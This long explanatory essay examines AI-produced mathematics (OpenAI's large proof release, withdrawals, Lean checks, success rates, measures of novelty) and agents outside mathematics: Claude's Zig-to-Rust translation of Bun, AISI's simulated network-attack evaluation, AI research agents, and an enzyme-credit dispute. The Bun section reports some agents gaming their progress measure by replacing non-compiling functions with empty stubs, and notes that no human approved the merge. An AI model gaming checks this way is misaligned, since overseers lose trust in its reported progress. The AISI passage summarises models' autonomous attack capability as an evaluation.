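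OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions among the changes. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

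The three withdrawals show that errors can spread between papers as well as between steps of one proof. Leech and colleagues give another example, a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release that no one had confirmed when Leech's group wrote.

Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4 percent) were withdrawn or revised in the first round of corrections. thezvi argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. This argument is reasonable for the best-known results but weaker for long papers that few people can read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said one paper on a favourite problem of his was so unintelligible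 that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. He said the community will take time to accept the rest.

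Even for the Lean proofs, someone has to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues said in their analysis that nobody had yet done this for the release. Reading a statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking a hundred-page proof, so Lean still saves a lot of human effort. But the comparison has to be repeated for every problem, usually by someone who knows the field.

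OpenAI later announced, on 26 October, that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, namely that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and five physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Other experts cannot yet read it, so the result remains unconfirmed.

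### Success rates over whole problem lists

The release gives what earlier announcements of AI proofs often lacked, a rough count of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate depends on which results we count:

| Results counted | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
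|---|---|---|
| Every published family | 372 | 9.3% |
| Those that claim a full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Those with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The failures also add to the computing time per published result. The advertised three hours is an average for the published results alone. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing for each result it published, which is more than ten times the advertised figure but still very little for a research result.

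A success rate of 9 percent on open problems is high compared with the start of the year. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) described a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in which only 1 to 2 percent succeeded, mostly on easier ones. The two lists contain different problems, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress. Leech and colleagues also cite a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The fall from 45 to 9 percent may be due to harder problems or less time for each one, and probably doesn't mean that the model got worse.

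The mathematician Terence Tao warned in January that successes spread quickly while failures rarely get published. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. But as Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on a list of 4,000. It will solve about 40 of them. Someone who sees only those 40 proofs can't tell this model from one that tried 40 problems and solved them all. The proofs are valid mathematics however many problems the model failed to solve, but we need to know about the failures to estimate how likely it is to solve the next problem.

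A mathematician who went through a long list and worked on the problems that looked manageable would also solve more than one who spent years on a single famous problem. A fair comparison between a model and a mathematician would give both the same list and a similar amount of effort. Some problems on a long list may be open mainly because few people have tried them, and a model can try them all.

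Who made the list also matters, because a model that helps choose its own problems may favour those that suit its methods. Its success rate would then be a weaker guide to how it performs on problems that mathematicians choose. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. They suggested that the model may have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

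The number of failures also affects how far to trust a proof that no person has checked. Suppose a model solves 9 percent of 4,000 problems and writes a false proof for each of the rest. An automatic grader that accepts every correct proof and 2 percent of the false ones would accept 360 correct proofs and about 73 false ones, so 17 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model solved only 1 percent of the problems, the same grader would accept 40 correct proofs and about 79 false ones, so two thirds of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

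These error rates are invented, but they show why a good grader isn't enough when successes are rare. A Lean proof almost eliminates the risk of a false argument, leaving mainly the risk that it proves the wrong statement. More than half of the October results have no Lean proof.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Researchers could then test later models on the same problems. Epoch AI makes a similar case for recording failures in its benchmark of open Erdős problems. Researchers could also look for patterns in the failures. If the model failed mostly on problems that later turn out to need long proofs, its limit may be how long a chain of steps it can sustain. If it also failed on many problems with short solutions, it more likely lacked a building block or didn't try one it had.

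## Are the results new ideas or new combinations of known ones?

We can similarly ask whether a model succeeded by combining pieces that mathematicians already had or by making a new one. Compositional search, as defined at the start, uses only known pieces. If a proof needed a new piece, the term describes at most part of how the model found the proof.

Mathematicians mostly answer this question by intuition. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who wrote part of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, misheard the news and thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He then tried to work out whether his relief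 was justified.

### Counting the hints

Gowers runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving. An informal measure of a proof's difficulty came up in the group's discussions, and he calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Similarly, a proof's difficulty is the length, in bits, of the shortest hints from which experts could rebuild it. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

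There is an obvious objection. An expert with unlimited time needs no hints, because she can try every possible sequence of them, and there are 2ᵏ sequences of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests a cost of roughly

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof once she has the hints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that time is in hours and that each guess at the hints costs one hour.

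| Bits of hints (k) | Hours to rebuild the proof (t) | 2ᵏ + t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| 8 | 100 | 356 |
| 12 | 10 | 4,106 |

The difficulty of this proof is the lowest total, 356. Twelve bits of hints would make the rest of the work easy, but an expert without help would have to find the right hints among 4,096 possibilities.

The formula assumes, in the guesser's favor, that she can tell within an hour that a hint leads nowhere. If she had to follow every wrong hint for the full 100 hours, trying all 256 eight-bit sequences would take 25,600 hours. Gowers acknowledges that the formula leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints, but thinks one can adjust for it.

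Some hints are also short but surprising. Gowers imagines a hint book in which common advice has short codes, so that "look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might take one bit each. But if experts give a conjecture only a 1 in 16 chance of being false, the advice to look for a counterexample gives them log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

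### Hints for the unit distance proof

Gowers's first hint to the expert is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalize Erdős's grid. Gowers thinks that she would then see the grid points as Gaussian integers and look for similar number systems without further help. The third hint, from Will Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. Sawin thought this would help a lot but would probably not make the rest routine.

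Gowers's impression is that the complete list would be fairly short, even allowing for surprise. Many of the other ideas were in the literature, and "look it up" is a small hint. He compares this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. He suspects that an expert would have needed quite a bit more help to find that proof, because it involved several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

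He says that he is speculating wildly, and nobody has counted the bits for either proof. He also doubts that a limit on hint length would protect mathematicians for long. That protection would last only if AI explored the possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he sees no obvious sign of that in the model's chain of thought. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

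One weakness of the measure is that it depends on which experts get the hints. A number theorist needs only a short hint to recall class field towers, while most people who study points in the plane would need a course on them. A model that has read both literatures needs shorter hints than almost any single person, so a proof can be "easy" for the model even if it was practically out of reach for everyone working on the problem.

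The other weakness is hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman warns in the same paper that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Gowers and Sawin wrote their hints after reading the answer, and the third hint contains the step that, according to Sawin, the natural first attempt gave people no reason to take.

Researchers could make the measurement less subjective by using a language model as the expert, choosing one whose training data ends before the proof appeared. Unlike a person, the model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier hints. If it finds the proof once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and once in 10 with it, the hint provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information.

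### Solving problems and building theory

An August essay on Schneier on Security sorts the AI results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Its main counterexample is to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced in July that Claude Fable had found it. The counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a huge number of candidates. The essay's example of a new use of known techniques is the unit distance proof, which is also a counterexample, so the two groups overlap.

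The essay's more important claim is that none of these results required an extensive new theory. It describes current models as very strong at recombining ideas and weak at building deep theory, but adds that this difference may not last long. Even OpenAI's Noam Brown said that month that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, makes a related distinction between problems and programs. In his area, arithmetic geometry, he thinks a clever argument is rarely enough to solve a well-known open problem, so many people spend their careers on long programs of theory. In May, he saw minimal impact from AI there, but he did not expect that to last. His February essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* imagines a library full of proofs written by superintelligent AIs. A reader would still have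 to work out which proofs matter and how they fit together.

Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. But he is more measured about the unit distance proof, in which he finds two changes of perspective. The first, keeping the primes fixed while the field varies, is familiar in arithmetic statistics, a branch of number theory. The second, letting the degree of the field grow, is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed number of dimensions. Victor Wang adds that growing degrees have been decisive in several other parts of mathematics. So even here, the original part is the use of a known technique on a problem where few people would have tried it.

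In August, Astra settled whether finite permutations can approximate every infinite group. Scientific American reports that the proof's key step also combined known ideas, from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

A model's solution can be surprising because it omits a step that people usually take. Erdős problem #1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability, while GPT solved it in its original form. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

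### After the October release

OpenAI's October release contains better candidates for new ideas. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who had proved the quasi-Riemann result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". But Kontorovich is judging the theorem's importance, which doesn't show whether the proof used new ideas or combined known ones.

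Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, studied OpenAI's proof concerning it with several other specialists. The conjecture is about long lists of equations of the form x − y = b, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The conjecture is that even if some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 percent is NP-hard, which in practice means that no fast method is likely to exist. In the abstract of a talk, reproduced on Planet Musings (2026), Moshkovitz says that she thinks of the proof's innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing data with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. Hadamard codes and noise tests are both old, but she considers the construction that combines them new.

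The number theorist Frank Calegari is harsher about the release as a whole. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he wrote in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog that the papers contain some outstanding ideas but are badly written and break the profession's rules for crediting earlier work. The missing credit makes originality harder to judge. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the companion paper that when people don't cite closely related work, their colleagues assume they didn't know it and had the idea independently. A model's training in some sense covers all of that work, so an uncited idea could be a rediscovery or could come from the training.

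### A 50-year-old conjecture with a short proof

Gowers's relief depended on the idea that a proof would be more alarming than a counterexample. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s conjecture about networks of points joined by lines. It says that one can choose loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. The conjecture excludes networks in which a single line is the only link between two parts, since no loop can contain that line.

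Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and got a bit more out of methods that people had already tried. Noga Alon, who contributed to the companion paper, was surprised that the proof was short. The prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up.

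The number of hints a result needs is hard to predict from whether it is a proof or a counterexample, or from how long the problem has been open. Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects more "hard" problems to turn out to have easy solutions. The cycle double cover proof fits the view that AI is finding combinations of known ideas that people could have found if they had kept trying.

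### Three pages on Landau–Siegel zeros

That explanation works less well for the Landau–Siegel problem, which concerns L-functions. These functions are related to the Riemann zeta function and control how primes divide among remainders, for example how many end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero of such a function at a real number very close to 1, and it would make primes much more common for some remainders than for others over a long range of numbers. One paper in the October release proves that there are no such zeros.

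Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians had posted much simpler proofs within a month. Ben Green of the University of Oxford got his through conversations with Astra and writes that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called the proof particularly elegant. Three other people used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify it further. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, got it down to three pages. He says the proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary, classical tools.

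The original proof may contain a great idea even if three pages of classical tools are enough, because a short proof can be very hard to find. Three pages hold about 9,000 characters. Even at one bit per character, that allows 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with about 2,700 digits. The length of a proof sets an upper limit on the hints an expert needs to find it, but this limit is too high to be useful. People also often simplify one another's work. Alon says that several simpler proofs of the n^(4/3) bound for unit distances followed the original, the shortest of them by László Székely. Nobody takes these as evidence that the first proof was unoriginal.

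The history of the problem is better evidence. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta that he and others had spent decades trying to prove that these zeros don't exist. They had the right training and wanted to solve the problem, so a lack of attention or a gap between fields doesn't explain their failure very well. Some steps must have been hard to think of, even if each tool was old.

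Bryce Kerr, who assembled another of the new proofs, asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. A record of his questions would give a rough idea of how many hints an expert needed, which is close to Gowers's measure.

### A test for three kinds of novelty

*OMEGA* (2025) tried to separate kinds of novelty by experiment. Its design follows the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three types. Its 40 problem templates let the researchers control which problems a model trains on and how the test problems differ from them.

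| Type | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in a figure with 8 sides | Do the same with 12 sides |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Solve an equation by testing a list of fractions | Solve an equation for which that method fails |

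One of the transformative problems is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The practised method would test 1, 2, 4 and their negatives, but none of these is a root. The substitution x = t − 2/t works because most terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. With s = t⁵, this becomes s² − 4s − 32 = 0, so s is 8 or −4, and either value gives x ≈ 0.196.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30 percent to 91 percent at the difficulty used in training, and it reached 83 percent on harder puzzles. On combinations of two skills, the gain was usually under 6 points. On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at zero. In one category it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some variants. In another, training lowered accuracy from 70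 percent to 40 percent.

These results are now dated. The model was small, and Yuan's experiments with nested functions later showed that practising pairs of skills can teach a model to combine them when practising single skills doesn't. We can't settle the transformative part in the same way with the 2026 proofs, because outsiders don't know what the models had practised. The design also shows how much "new" depends on the solver. The substitution that solves the equation above is centuries old, but a student who thought of it alone would still have done something impressive, while a model trained on a textbook containing it would only be recalling it.

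### Can the two be separated?

New ideas can't be distinguished from new combinations of known ones at the level of individual logical steps, because every Lean proof combines the same small set of rules, whoever wrote it. Even Guth and Katz's proof, Gowers's example of a proof with major new ideas, relied on nineteenth-century results about surfaces. Its new idea was to apply them to distances between points, and people also describe the unit distance proof as a new use of known results. Gowers expects any remaining difference between human and AI mathematicians to be one of degree. Litt told Castelvecchi that nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good at mathematics, or whether people have some "secret sauce".

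A more useful test might be whether a proof helps solve other problems. A new idea can become a building block that shortens the hints experts need elsewhere. Gowers notes that the tools Guth and Katz introduced helped solve many further problems. Thomas Bloom asks whether any given AI proof has taught us something new, and his answer for the unit distance proof is a moderate yes. The proof showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

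This test is close to what Tao has argued since October. In a Caltech lecture reported in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (The Indian Express), he called solving problems only a means to broader ends. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that, in his view, solved problems were always a proxy for insight and new concepts. But the test takes years, and it can't start until people understand the proofs.

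The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be the hardest result to classify. Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper in English. Independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that the steps are valid, but somebody will have to work through those lines to find out whether the proof contains a new type of mathematics or a new connection.

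## How well does it work outside mathematics?

In mathematics, Lean can check a formal proof using only some computing time. Most other fields have no such check. If easy checks make long chains possible, models should do best where a test is quick and reliable, and worse where it takes an expert or a laboratory. Four cases from 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Ordered from the easiest steps to check to the hardest, they are the translation of a large program, a simulated attack on a computer network, two AI research projects and the discovery of an enzyme system.

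### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Developers also use it to install packages, bundle code and run tests, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to free memory themselves. A program that frees memory too early may later read unrelated data from the same place, and one that never frees it uses more and more memory. Rust, another language, prevents most of these mistakes by freeing memory automatically and refusing to compile faulty code.

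*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. The report is therefore a company's account of its own product, but the code is public and outsiders have examined parts of it.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common pattern of Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents then went through every data field in the program and recorded how long its memory had to last. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448, with up to 64 agents working at once.

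For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the translated code called a library function to close a connection, then immediately freed memory that the library still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

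None of the translated code worked at this stage. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents, and the agents used the list as their work queue. The list's length was also an imperfect measure of progress, because some agents shortened it by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones, which compiled but left the program further from working. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

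The tests came next. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests can run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers about a year, but nobody has tried it.

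He mostly designed and supervised the process. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's structure, then spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When he saw a recurring problem, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, agents that shared a copy of the code kept disturbing one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Before merging the new version, he compared some of it with the Zig original and made sure the tests were really running.

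Sumner's agents also had a complete solution in another language, which nobody has for an open mathematical problem. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, they had the plan from the start, and most of the work was carrying it out. The agents still had to search for the causes of failing tests, but they could quickly check whether a repair had worked.

### What people found in the new code

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

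One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something expected to be true is false. Zig runs the code inside Bun's assertions in every version of the program. The Rust code used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from the version that users install. One of these assertions also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needs for live updates, so some live updates failed in the users' version even though they worked in the programmers' version.

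In another case, the agents left a temporary value in place. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

The compiler also didn't check all of the program's memory use. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", and inside it they have to uphold some of the memory rules themselves. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Its first recommendation was to repair functions that were labelled "safe" but weren't. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one that could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned. So the program could compile and pass every test but still lack some of the memory safety that the translation was meant to provide.

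According to the AI-assisted analysis by michaellady (2026), in *Lessons learned*, no human reviewer formally approved the change before the merge, and a security check soon afterwards found 36 problems an attacker might be able to reach. The team also dropped three automatic repairs, one because it introduced a new memory error. The agents had judged the program's behaviour only by the existing tests, and had not compared the two versions' results on fresh inputs.

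michaellady also notes that some tests changed in the last 48 hours before the merge. Sumner says that he skipped or deleted none, and he gives an innocent explanation for at least one failure. A test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needs less memory for each level and simply read the file.

The new version has worked reasonably well in use. Claude Code has run on it since June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting a copy. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's own conditions, but warned that people still had to audit the unsafe code.

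The first stable release came on 20 August, according to Willison. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixed issues and mark about 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Some of these regressions may come from the translation and others from the many new features in that release, but the notes don't separate the two.

### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

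In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 successes could be partly luck, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

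The average number of steps and the number of completions measure different things. A model that always got stuck at the 31st step would average 30 steps but never take over the network. A second model that failed at the first step half of the time and otherwise reached the end would average only 16 steps, the same average as Opus 4.6. A defender should worry more about the second model because it would take over the network in half of its attempts.

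Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts in April, or 220 steps in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the seven failed attempts, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6, so most of Mythos's lead in the average came from the three attempts it completed.

The figures are also weak evidence that one or two steps late in the chain are especially hard. A model that had the same chance of failing at every step, stopped at its first failure and averaged 22 steps would complete the chain in about 46 percent of attempts. Mythos completed it in 30 percent. Hard late steps would explain the difference, but so would chance, since a model with a true rate of 46 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

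Mythos had less of an advantage on short, separate exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos completed more than 85 percent of AISI's "Apprentice" tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. This fits the idea that models can do equally well on separate tasks but differ in their skill at long chains. But some steps of the simulated attack may be harder than any Apprentice task, and Mythos may just have been better at those steps.

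A step on the simulated network is easy to check, because an action either gives the model new access or it doesn't. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the network had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so the model could check a step by trying it and lose only time and tokens if it failed. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert somebody who then locks the attacker out. The results are therefore good evidence about weakly defended networks but not about well-defended ones. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

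### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. No test suite can determine whether a research finding is worth publishing, so a researcher from the original team, who had already spent months on the question, graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

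One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate GPU credits.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

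The agents were poor at judging how much evidence a conclusion needs. The one working on changed data tested several approaches on small datasets, mostly with artificial changes. After all the approaches failed, it argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained.

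The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first one, ignored the other two and stopped after five hours.

Neither agent responded well to criticism. A separate review agent read the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, including the small, hand-picked sets of examples. But it listed these alongside minor complaints, and the two agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have designed better experiments. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

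After repeated rejections, the agents rarely started over, as a human researcher might. They could have done so by giving the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

Some of the failures had little to do with research. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. An agent can count pages with almost no effort, so the effort of checking can't explain this mistake. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost instructions as they condensed their notes over several days.

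To find out whether the problem lay in the harness or the model, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the question about changed data in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The model improved by finding a real dataset, but again did not run large enough experiments or make a new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

These results come from only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Some project leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge could have influenced the design. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion. Still, the graders' main complaints were specific, and the review agent made many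 of them too.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case training could use the AI reviews as rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. A test of whether the models can recognise good research would have to include some good papers.

### Who discovered the enzymes?

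An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

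The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model can "help" in several ways. It may propose a hypothesis, for example that two neighbouring genes produce enzymes that work together. This resembles the mathematical cases, since the model combines known facts about genes, proteins and reactions. But how impressive the hypothesis is depends on what the model already knew. Claude did more of the work if the researchers gave it only raw data than if they told it what they thought the enzymes did, in which case it may have repeated part of their answer. A dated record of the conversations would help to show what they told it.

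A hypothesis then needs a laboratory test. Researchers typically make the protein, mix it with the substance it should act on, and measure whether the expected product appears. They repeat this without the enzyme to check that the enzyme causes the reaction. The test can take days or weeks, and a failure is hard to interpret because even if the hypothesis is right, the protein may have folded badly or the mixture may have lacked a metal that the enzyme needs. Even a success shows only that the reaction happens in a test tube, and the living cell may use the enzyme for something else.

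To establish who was first, we need to know who found what and when, which a good hypothesis or a successful test doesn't show. If its account is right, the Copenhagen group was working on the system long before Anthropic's announcement, though Claude may still have contributed a later step. A search of the published literature can't rule out earlier work, because another laboratory may have studied a system for years without publishing.

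Anthropic's claim is therefore weak evidence that a model can take a biological discovery from the first idea to a confirmed result, but better evidence that a model can help people who already know a lot about a system. Most of the better-documented mathematical collaborations also worked this way.

### Does the cost of checking explain the differences?

The time each trial takes can matter even more than its cost. Even with a perfect progress signal, the earlier search with five steps and 100 candidates for each can take 500 trials. Run one at a time, they would take a little over eight hours at a minute each, but about 19 years at two weeks each. A laboratory that could test 100 candidates at once would finish the two-week trials in ten weeks, but would still pay for up to 500 experiments.

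| Case | Cost of a check | Delay | Does passing mean success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun translation | Computing time | Short enough for 135 test builds in about a week | For the behaviour that the tests cover, but not for memory safety |
| Simulated network | Time and tokens | Short | In the simulation, but not on a defended network |
| AI research | Computing for an experiment, an expert's time for a verdict | Up to hours for an experiment, days for a verdict | A working experiment may still answer the question badly |
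| Enzyme system | Materials and laboratory staff | Often days or weeks | A reaction in a test tube doesn't show what a cell does or who was first |

The models did best where checks were cheap and fast, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason. Sumner's agents used computing worth about 55 times each research agent's budget for model calls. They also ran on a different model, had an experienced engineer supervising them, and could copy from the old program. A team writing a completely new program might do much worse, even with the same compiler and an equally large test suite.

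The cases also reached the public in different ways. Sumner wrote about a translation that had worked, and he might not have published such a long account of a failure. Kirgis and colleagues fixed their questions in advance and reported the failures. Anthropic chose which biological result to announce. The success rates in these fields could therefore differ more or less than the four cases suggest.

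The research agents also show that a quick check isn't always enough. Their AI reviews were fast and identified many of the right problems, but repeated "reject" verdicts didn't show the agents whether they were getting closer. Sumner's agents could see the number of failing test files fall from 972 to 23. Being able to see progress may therefore explain more of the difference than the speed of the check does.

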